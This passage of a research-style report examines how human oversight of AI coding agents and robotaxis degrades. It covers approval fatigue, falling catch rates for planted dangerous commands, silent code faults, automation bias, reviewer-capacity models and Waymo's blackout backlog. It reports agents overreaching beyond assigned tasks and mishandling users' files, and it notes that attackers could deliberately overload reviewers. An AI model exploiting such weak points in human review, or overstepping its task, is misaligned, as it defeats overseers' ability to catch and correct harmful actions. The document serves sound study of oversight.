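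The other experiment varied the number of requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group of 34 had to approve or deny each action. For another group of 44, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached.

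People who saw all 18 requests spent 142 seconds on them, or about 8 seconds each. Those who saw ten spent 120 seconds, or 12 seconds each, so removing 44% of the requests saved only 16% of the time. The remaining requests may have been harder, or people with fewer requests may have looked longer at each. Either way, a planner who allowed 8 seconds per request for the group with ten would have set aside only two-thirds of the time people needed. Spending more time on each request did not raise detection. The group with 18 requests blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and the group with ten blocked 53.9%, a gap small enough to be chance.

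### Attention over a session

The longer people work on a monotonous task, the more likely they are to make a serious error. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) treats it as well established by experiment.

Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is the closest thing to a measurement of how load affects human review of agent requests. Paid testers blocked 13.6% of the commands overall, but their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The company's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not change with session length.

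Fatigue may not explain all of the decline. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the point at which the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may include many who clicked quickly from the start. The low catch rate at the beginning is more worrying than the later fall. Testers who had seen few requests still approved about five dangerous commands out of six, so even if rest fully restored their attention, they would catch only 17%.

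In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew some Python six programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automated tests fail, and in two it had a silent fault that the tests did not reveal. Participants found and fixed the silent fault in 28 of the 71 attempts with a usable result, or 39%.

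When a silent fault came immediately after a task with failing tests, participants resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Seeing the agent fail apparently made people more careful, but only until it completed a task correctly. The second figure comes from only six people, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

Participants resolved 28% of silent faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. In between, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their first three solutions had performed. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but people who learn that they have missed faults have a good reason to look harder. Most people who approve an agent's requests never get this feedback.

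### Faults that are rare

Reviewers also miss more faults when faults are rare, a pattern known as the prevalence effect. Researchers have found it in baggage screening and radiology. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) measured it by having students classify images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When the students knew that 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. As the share of cancerous cells rose, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms.

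Some of this is statistically sound. Suppose a doubtful image is three times as likely to come from a cancerous cell as from a healthy one. If half of all cells are cancerous, the chance that this one is cancerous is 75%. If only a tenth are, the chance is 25%, and someone who wants to be right as often as possible should answer "healthy". But if a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the reviewer should flag any image with a risk above 1 in 11, including this one. Reviewers who are told to be accurate will therefore miss too many faults when faults are rare and a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

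Adding reviewers may not help if they decide by majority vote. Three independent reviewers who each catch 48.9% of the cancerous cells would together catch only 48.4%. If one reviewer's flag were enough, they would catch 87%, but with more false alarms. The true figure would probably be below 87%, because Epping and colleagues argue that the prevalence effect pushes reviewers towards the same mistakes.

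They also tested a remedy with 290 users of a crowdsourcing app for medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and users got feedback on these. The rest were unlabelled, and 20% of them were cancerous in every condition. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous as well, users missed roughly 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, users missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Detection therefore depends on how many errors reviewers have learned to expect as well as how many there are, so an organisation that seeds errors to measure its detection rate may also change that rate.

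Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no helped too. In the condition with 20% cancerous feedback images, the combined yes-or-no votes of nine users missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Combined probabilities missed fewer, but Epping and colleagues found that they were consistently too low and corrected them using the images with known answers. Correcting each user's estimates and then the combined ones cut the miss rate to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. A review team could try the same correction if its members gave probabilities and it had enough items with known answers.

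Cell images are not AI output, but dangerous requests from agents are probably much rarer than one in ten, so the effect could be stronger when people review those requests. In the experiments with agents, people caught a smaller share of the problems when problems were rarer. Overreaching actions were 39% of Yan's requests, and people who saw all of them blocked 60%. Silent faults were a third of Dissanayake's tasks, and participants resolved 39%. Anthropic planted one dangerous command per session, and testers caught 14%. However, the tasks, people and stakes also differed between these experiments. An experiment that changed only the share of dangerous requests would be a much better test of the effect.

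### Passing tests and automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

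A passing test can influence code reviewers in the same way as advice. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants that the automated tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement, but participants still missed most of the faults that the tests did not catch. In 79% of these misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager who asked reviewers whether they were sure would therefore have found few of the failures.

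Time was a better guide to whether participants resolved the silent fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairing the fault, so it doesn't follow that five more minutes of reading would have revealed it. Participants who caught the fault spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, so software that measures attention by keystrokes and clicks would have scored them lower.

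The resolution rate for silent faults also rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A team that chooses reviewers for their experience with agents rather than their programming skill may therefore detect fewer faults than it expects.

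Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the planted errors when the rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. A single detection rate therefore means little without a description of the errors it covers.

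Rates of automation bias depend on who is reviewing. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid crowd workers with no stake in the task, while experts doing tasks from their own work showed weak effects or none. Anthropic's testers resemble the crowd workers, so developers protecting their own files may do better than 13.6%.

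Besides resisting bad advice, reviewers have to improve on the system's own judgement. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who answered questions with help from a language model were no more accurate than the model alone. They were more accurate on questions the model got wrong if they had also read arguments for both possible answers. This exploratory finding suggests that reviewers need evidence against the output as well as more time to look at it.

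### When skipping a check is rational

Fatigue and bias are psychological explanations for careless review. Bartolucci and Vivo offer an economic one, in which a reviewer who never tires still checks less when the queue is long. Their reviewer glances at an AI draft, judges the chance π that it contains an error, and then decides how long to spend on it. Each hour of review costs θ, because other tasks have to wait. An error that escapes costs K, and the reviewer's effectiveness κ determines how quickly review removes the remaining risk. After r hours the remaining risk is π × e^(−κr), so the reviewer wants to minimise

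θ × r + K × π × e^(−κr)

The first moment of review reduces the expected loss at a rate of κ × K × π per hour. It is worth starting only if this exceeds θ, which means that

π > θ/(κK)

The right-hand side is the checking threshold, the cost of attention divided by the value of checking. The reviewer lets drafts through unread if their risk is below the threshold, and checks the others until their remaining risk falls to it. A higher threshold therefore lets more drafts through unchecked and leaves more risk in the ones the reviewer checks.

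In the model, attention costs more as the reviewer gets closer to full capacity, because an extra minute spent on one draft then delays the rest of the queue by more. Bartolucci and Vivo work through a case in which tasks keep arriving at the same rate but risky drafts become more common. The reviewer needs more time for them, more errors come back as rework, and utilisation rises from 50% to 62%. The cost of attention triples, and the threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. With their values (κ = 2 and K = 2) and time in hours, the rule gives these results:

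| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Checking threshold | 10.6% | 32.9% |
| Review time for a draft with 50% risk | 46 min | 13 min |
| Share of that draft's risk removed | 79% | 34% |
| Review time for a draft with 30% risk | 31 min | None |

The threshold triples while the reviewer still has more than a third of the day free, so a manager who looked only at utilisation would see no cause for concern. These numbers come from assumed values and a single reviewer. The direction of the change is more general, because any reviewer who weighs the harm from delay will check less as delays grow.

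*Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses a similar rule for checking a whole document. If a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error loses ten hours, checking saves time on average when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. The test of this rule used an AI reviewer, which checked more as the stated error rate rose but did not follow the rule exactly. The test does not show how closely people would follow it.

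Interviews give some support to both explanations. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described checking less when the stakes were low, time was short or the system had done well before. That is close to what Bartolucci and Vivo's rule prescribes. But one user also said that when really busy they might not notice they had stopped thinking about the output, which is hard to call a calculation.

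Even the decline in Anthropic's test could be rational. Suppose a user has seen 20 requests, one of them dangerous, and so estimates the risk at 5%. After 50 more harmless requests, the estimate falls to 1 in 70, or 1.4%. If reading a request is worth the effort only when the risk is above 3%, the user now has good reason to stop reading, even without being tired.

The two explanations call for different remedies. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving reviewers between tasks and tracking how their acceptance rates shift as they tire, which should help if fatigue is the problem. A rested reviewer who skips checks because the queue is long will keep skipping them until the queue gets shorter, checking gets quicker or a missed error has worse consequences for the reviewer. The last of these is easy to overlook because K in the model includes harm to customers, which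 a reviewer may never hear about. A reviewer who considers only part of K will set the threshold too high even when the queue is short.

The economic rule also depends on how well the reviewer can judge risk at a glance. A reviewer following it would let silent faults through, because the code looks right and the tests pass. When Dissanayake's participants missed a fault, they were usually confident in their judgment, which suggests they had underestimated the risk. Better warning signs would help such reviewers more than extra time would.

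### A fatigue curve and the best escalation rate

If reviewers get worse with every item, sending them more items can make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan (2026) simulates this for a filter that gives each action of a coding agent a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity. Each further review lowers the chance of a catch by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, for example, the chance is 50% at the 50th review and 20% at the 65th.

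Dangerous actions can get through in two ways. If the filter escalates few actions, it lets many dangerous ones run without review. If it escalates many, the reviewer is worn out by the time some of the dangerous ones arrive. The simulation used 125 actions, and the best escalation rate was between the extremes:

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best rate | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
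|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from a simulation. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people. A language model scored the risk of the less obvious actions. The three raters used to measure how much reviewers disagree about risk were also language models, each told to play a different kind of reviewer. Turan labelled the actions himself and chose many hard cases, so the high share of dangerous actions that get through is weak evidence about ordinary use.

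The best escalation rate is also far higher than the word "capacity" suggests. It is 64%, or 80 reviews, even for a reviewer whose accuracy starts to fall after ten. The filter is so poor at these hard cases that a tired reviewer with a 20% chance of catching a problem is better than no reviewer. A team that treated the capacity C as the number of items to escalate would escalate too few.

A short calculation shows when an extra escalation does harm. Suppose a reviewer has n items to review, each dangerous with probability p, and the chance of catching a dangerous one falls from r(1) at the first item to r(n) at the last. Adding an item at the front, with probability q of being dangerous, pushes all the others back one place. The expected number of catches changes by

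q × r(1) − p × (r(1) − r(n + 1))

The extra item does more good than harm only if q/p is greater than 1 − r(n + 1)/r(1). If detection falls from 100% to 20%, as in Turan's simulation, the item must be more than 80% as risky as the average of the others. If it falls from 17% to 5%, as in Anthropic's test, the item must be more than 71% as risky. This threshold depends only on the proportional decline in detection, so Turan's argument does not require reviewers who start out perfect. The argument also depends on the decline being caused by the number of earlier reviews. If reviewers get worse because dangerous items are rare, a filter that removes harmless requests could improve their detection at any load.

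No published study appears to have fitted a full curve of this kind to data on people reviewing agents' actions. Turan lists such a study as the obvious next step. Anthropic published its test two months later, but gave only the rates for early requests and for requests that came after 50 or more others. To draw the curve, an experimenter would have to place dangerous requests at random positions, vary session length independently of how fast people work, and test the same reviewers again after a break.

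Attackers may also deliberately overload reviewers, a risk that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) links to approval fatigue.

### What approval rates can show

AI developers have published more about how often people approve agents' requests than about how carefully they read them. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code followed an earlier figure of 93% from Anthropic, but neither figure comes with the time users spent on each request. Yan's 8 seconds is a rough guide, but it comes from a simulation with plain-language descriptions, and users may take longer to understand a raw command or give it less attention.

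A high approval rate alone does not prove careless review. Suppose 1,000 requests include 20 dangerous ones. A careful reviewer who refuses 18 of these and 12 harmless ones approves 97%. A careless reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97% but on average stops fewer than one of the dangerous ones. The approval rate depends on how many requests are dangerous, the share of dangerous ones caught, and how many harmless ones are refused, so none of the three can be worked out from the approval rate alone.

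*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests from the company's coding agent to act outside its restricted environment. The same reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. It approved nearly everything in normal use because nearly everything was acceptable. Anthropic's 97% approval rate could in principle have the same explanation, but the low catch rate among its testers is evidence against that.

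Data from real use suggest the same, though less clearly. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose the mode themselves and may have picked manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, not to use in general.

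Approval rates also leave out requests that users have chosen not to see. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests altogether or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with requests turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. These users may still have a normal approval rate for the few requests they see.

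Some users of AI coding agents supervise them without approving each action. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which describes an Anthropic study, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, which could be a better use of their attention than answering every approval request.

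But watching works only if the user sees the problem before the damage is done. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. The reports do not show how many users work this way without trouble, so they cannot be used to estimate the risk per session. In those 80 cases, a log of approvals would have contained no human decision on the harmful action.

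## One person supervising many systems

A developer can run several coding agents at once if each works for a while before it needs attention. For the same reason, one person at a robotaxi company can assist many cars. Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines that one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. Their simple formula for it works for averages but fails when many machines need help at once.

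### The fan-out formula

The formula uses two durations. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a machine before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring the machine back to that level. While one machine runs alone, the person can attend to others in turn, and neglect time divided by interaction time gives the number of others. Counting the original machine as well,

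fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a coding agent works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, its supervisor can attend to ten other agents in the meantime, so the fan-out is 11. This works only if each agent needs help just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one, which keeps the supervisor busy all the time (a utilisation of 1).

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the time that a machine spends waiting for attention:

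fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent waits 1.5 minutes on average, the fan-out falls from 11 to 10 ÷ 2.5 + 1 = 5.

A machine may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or because the supervisor has not noticed that it needs help. The formula treats both waits alike, but they take different amounts of the supervisor's time. A supervisor who takes 1.5 minutes to notice each request, and does nothing else in that time, loses 2.5 minutes per request, so the formula's answer of 5 is correct. When a machine waits in a queue, the supervisor is helping another machine, and the formula has already counted that work as interaction time.

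A queueing calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the supervisor notices every request at once, and that neglect and interaction times are exponentially distributed, with averages of 10 minutes and 1 minute. The counting argument behind Erlang C applies, except that an agent already waiting cannot send another request.

| Agents | Supervisor busy | Average wait | Share of time each agent is working |
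|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 0.5 min | 87% |
| 9 | 73% | 1.4 min | 81% |
| 11 | 84% | 2.1 min | 76% |
| 15 | 96% | 4.6 min | 64% |

Here the average wait reaches 1.5 minutes between nine and ten agents, about twice the number the extended formula gives. The wait also grows with the number of agents, so an analyst who measures it with four cannot assume it would be the same with ten.

Interaction time is also easy to underestimate, because it includes the time a person needs to remember what the machine was doing and understand its current situation. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation, and they could not separate it from the rest of the interaction in their data. If a developer needs two extra minutes to reorient to each agent's task, the fan-out in the example falls from 11 to about 4, even without counting any time agents spend waiting.

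### An experiment with four simulated aircraft

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting in a simulated mission against enemy air defences. Twelve people each supervised four unmanned aircraft, which flew themselves along planned routes to several targets. The participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened and get the aircraft to their targets on time. Nine were military officers or in officer training, and nine had some piloting experience, but none had operated unmanned aircraft in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

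Cummings and Mitchell gave the participants four versions of the software, with three people using each:

| Version | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a table |
| Passive | Drew the schedule as a timeline |
| Active | Also marked busy periods ahead and recommended changes |
| Superactive | Drew the timeline, and armed and fired weapons unless the participant objected within 30 seconds |

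The software recorded three durations. Participants took an average of 81.5 seconds to deal with an aircraft once they had selected it. Waits in a queue averaged 35.0 seconds, and waits caused by the participant not noticing a problem averaged 263.7 seconds. These last waits made up 63% of the combined time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

Cummings and Mitchell then put the times from the busier session into both versions of the formula. Counting the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. The drop was still 36% with the superactive software, which did most of the routine work, because participants failed to notice when an aircraft needed them. With the active software, participants unexpectedly spent their spare moments trying to perfect the schedule using the computer's recommendations, lost track of the aircraft, and struggled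 to control even the four they had.

These percentages come from the formula. The experiment did not test whether people fail at the numbers of aircraft the formula predicts, because everyone supervised four. With three people per version, it is also weak evidence about which software is best. The time that problems went unnoticed did not differ significantly overall between versions, but it did differ significantly with the number of unexpected events. The measure of noticing is also rough. It counted participants as unaware if an aircraft needed help and they were doing nothing, so it would have included someone who was studying the map without touching the mouse.

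Cummings and Mitchell write that the extended formula sets an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control and is not meant to predict the exact number. It also assumes that the vehicles are alike and independent, so that a problem with one does not make problems with the others more likely. Cars from one company that drive in the same city and run the same software are not independent in this sense.

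### Waymo's assistants and the San Francisco blackout

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When one of its cars meets an ambiguous situation, it can ask a remote assistant, who answers a question or suggests a path. The car's software decides whether to follow the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

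That is about 43 cars per assistant, but no assistant watches a fixed group. A car's request goes to a free assistant, who answers it and returns to the pool. The software brings each request to someone's attention, which largely removes the problem that dominated the aircraft experiment, although requests can still queue.

It is hard to tell from the ratio how busy the assistants are. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo was giving over 400,000 rides a week, so the assistants had up to 106 seconds for each ride. If rides needed an average of 10 seconds of help, the assistants would be busy 9% of the time, and if they needed a minute, 57%. Waymo does not publish the average. The assistants are also not interchangeable, because they can take only the kinds of request for which they are certified, and the 70 include a team that deals with collisions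 and emergency services. By September 2026 the fleet had grown to over 3,800 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, but Waymo does not seem to have published a newer count of assistants.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for an assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. For the first few hours they had no notable difficulty. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at dark junctions until an assistant replied, which added to the congestion. Waymo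 suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

During those eleven hours, Waymo's cars stopped in the area for two minutes or more 1,593 times. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the backlog caused fewer than 1,593. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars also crossed over 7,000 dark signals that day. They could usually manage without help, but there were so many crossings that the small share needing help was enough to overwhelm the assistants.

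*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another delayed a bus by 41. Waymo cars also got in the way of fire crews at two fires, one of them at the substation. The agency warns that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

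Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Even if they had spent all of that time talking to Waymo, the calls would have occupied one person for only about half of the five hours. A few people reserved for the hotline could probably have answered most of the calls promptly, though moving the cars would have taken more staff. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 and said that the surge in assistance requests had also slowed the hotline. The hotline had previously failed in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in all without getting an effective response.

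Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune that the blackout revealed an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo's timeline supports him in part, since almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. But the city received most of its reports about the cars between 6 and 8 pm, after service had stopped. People may have reported problems late, but a suspension also leaves cars on the street that must still cross dark junctions to park or return to a depot. To prevent the backlog, Waymo would probably have had to act before 5 pm, while the queue still looked normal.

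In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates about another possible cause. If a company sorts and assigns requests badly, delays can grow beyond what a shortage of assistants would produce. Smith noticed that some of the stopped cars were blocking others. An assistant who takes requests in order of arrival may answer one from a car that cannot move because the car in front is still waiting for help. That answer is wasted, and the car may have to send another request. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had since created a kind of triage system to decide which problems to handle first. This fits Smith's explanation but does not prove that the order of answers caused the delays in December.

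### Requests with a shared cause

A small connection between machines can have a large effect on a big fleet. Suppose that each of 800 cars has a 5% chance of asking for help in any given minute, which makes 40 requests a minute on average. If n cars ask with probability q, and the correlation between any two of them is r, then

variance of requests per minute = n × q × (1 − q) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

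If the cars are independent, r is 0 and the standard deviation is about 6. A team that can answer 60 requests a minute would almost never receive more than that. If r is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 18, and 60 requests is slightly more than one standard deviation above the average. The average number of requests and the ratio of cars to assistants are the same in both cases. A correlation of 0.01 is far too weak to notice by comparing two cars.

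Large call centres can run close to full capacity because thousands of callers decide independently when to call, so random variations in demand largely cancel out. A larger fleet of AI systems gives no such protection when a shared cause makes many of them need help at once. For example, if a company has hundreds of AI agents that all depend on one database and the database fails, they may all need human help within a minute.

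Kingman's approximation estimates how much such bursts lengthen the average wait. It replaces the variability factor (1 + c²)/2 with (a² + c²)/2, where c is still the standard deviation of review times divided by their average, and a is the same ratio for the gaps between arrivals. Bursts make these gaps depend on each other, so it is better to estimate a² as the variance of the number of arrivals in a long period divided by the average number. If requests always come in groups of five, and the groups arrive independently, a² is 5.

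For several reviewers, the same factor multiplies the Erlang C wait. The table applies this to the earlier team of six, with 50 items an hour and exponential review times averaging 6 minutes. For comparison, it also includes an exact calculation, which is possible for this simple pattern.

| Items that arrive together | Average wait, approximation | Average wait, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 min | 3.5 min |
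| 5 | 10.6 min | 14.0 min |
| 10 | 19.4 min | 28.2 min |

Utilisation is 83% in every row. The approximation correctly shows that bursts make the wait several times longer, but it underestimates the wait because it leaves out some of the delay caused by items arriving together. When ten items reach six idle reviewers at once, four of the items still have to wait.

These results assume that the team can keep up on average and that bursts are a normal part of its week. In a blackout, requests may exceed capacity for hours. Kingman's approximation does not apply then, because utilisation is above 1, but a simpler calculation can be used.

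Suppose that 20 assistants support the 800 cars. Each car normally drives for 20 minutes between requests, and each request takes an assistant 20 seconds. The assistants can answer 60 requests a minute and are busy about two-thirds of the time, so the cars hardly ever wait. Then the power fails, and each car needs help three times as often, after every 6 minutes and 40 seconds of driving. The cars now send 120 requests a minute, twice as many as the assistants can answer. The backlog grows until so many cars have stopped that the others send only 60 requests a minute. At that point 400 cars are driving and 400 are stopped. Of the stopped cars, 20 are getting help and 380 are waiting, each for more than six minutes.

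The example has 40 cars per assistant both before and during the power cut. That ratio is close to Waymo's, but the other numbers are only illustrative. The power cut shortens the neglect time, which lowers the fan-out from 61 cars per assistant to 21, so twenty assistants can support only 420 cars. A planner therefore needs to know the fan-out both for an ordinary day and for the worst conditions in which the fleet will keep driving.

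Ten extra assistants would help, but about 170 cars would still be waiting at any moment. Keeping up would take nearly twice the normal staff, and a team that size would have little to do on other days. The original 20 could barely keep up if better software halved the number of requests during the power cut, or if the company withdrew half of the cars before they got stuck. The calculation leaves out the traffic jams caused by stopped cars. These would probably lead to more requests and make early action more valuable.

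Waymo's changes mostly follow this logic. It told the commission that it can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests for confirmation. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo said at the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training, but it would not say when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

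These are sensible fixes for a power cut, but they protect less well against other shared causes, because both the alert and the extra context concern dark traffic lights. An earthquake could block many roads at once while the lights stayed on. Smith also raises the possibility that a disaster could cut off wireless communication, leaving the cars unable to reach an assistant however many were on duty. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, reports that traffic jams in the city on 4 July 2026 added to public scrutiny of the cars, but the jams alone are not evidence of another backlog of requests.

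### What companies disclose about remote assistance

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistants to seven American companies that operate self-driving vehicles, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report, says that all seven refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Without that figure, nobody outside a company can calculate how busy its assistants are or how many vehicles each could support. The inquiry came from one senator's office rather than a committee, and the companies chose what to answer.

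The companies were more open about who the assistants are and where they work. About half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines, and Waymo is the only one of the seven companies to use assistants abroad. Several companies described working hours and breaks. Assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks work 12-hour shifts, according to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, says in its letter that it requires a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work.

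In one question, Markey asked for the average and worst-case time between a vehicle's request and a person beginning to respond, which is the wait that queueing models predict. Most of the answers instead gave the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and assistant, which averages between 80 and 300 milliseconds. Waymo added that the average time from request to answer, including the assistant's work, is "a matter of seconds". None of the published letters gives a worst-case wait. Markey's report also concentrates on signal delays and criticises Waymo because signals take 100 milliseconds longer to reach its assistants abroad. In the blackout, cars stood still for minutes, more than a thousand times that difference.

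In its letter, published with Interiano's, Waymo treats the frequency of requests and the ratio of assistants to vehicles as trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. May Mobility argues that the figures would mislead because companies measure requests differently. This objection has some merit. Waymo's cars sometimes request advice even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. A company with cautious software could therefore report many requests even if few of its cars depend on the answers. But the objection does not apply to the time vehicles spend stopped in traffic waiting for a person, because that measure means the same thing at every company.

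Requests that cars resolve by themselves could also make the system look less vulnerable than it is. On an ordinary day, these requests leave the queue early and take little or none of an assistant's time. At a dark junction, the cars that had asked for confirmation waited until they got it. If a shared event produces mainly requests that cars cannot resolve alone, the assistants' workload can rise much faster than the number of requests. Waymo says it plans staffing from request rates by city, time of day, and expected trips and mileage. Such forecasts suit normal variation in demand but would not predict a power cut.

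Two other letters describe ways to limit the harm from a backlog. Aurora says a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. That works if the vehicle has somewhere safe to stop, which a car in the middle of a junction may not. Zoox says it monitors in real time how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, will call in more of them, move work to another centre or reduce the number of available robotaxis. Reducing the number of robotaxis protects against any shared cause, even one the company has not foreseen, if the company does it early enough. In its letter, Zoox does not say how busy the assistants have to be before it acts.

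The letters also describe audits, coaching and retraining, but give no figures for how often assistants are wrong. The companies say their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. Markey's report casts doubt on this, citing a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents. The Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. A company that bases its fan-out only on how quickly assistants answer could therefore set it too high.

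Companies sometimes disclose more when a regulator asks. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that on 9 January 2026 Waymo would not tell the state commission how many of its cars had stalled in the blackout. Three weeks later Waymo disclosed that there had been 1,593 stops, but said it was not giving up its claim to keep such data confidential. San Francisco still has no access to records of where each stop happened and how long it lasted, which the city says it needs for emergency planning.

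### Rules on response times and ratios

The California DMV announced new state rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), since 1 July companies have had to staff a hotline for emergency services so that someone who knows the vehicle's situation answers within 30 seconds. Remote assistants need training, certification and a driving licence, which may be foreign. The committee's summary mentions no required ratio of assistants to vehicles.

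A limit on response time is better than a ratio in one important respect, because it applies during a blackout as much as on a quiet day. A company can meet it with more staff, fewer cars or software that needs less help. But this limit covers only calls from emergency services, so a car may still wait for an assistant for as long as the queue lasts.

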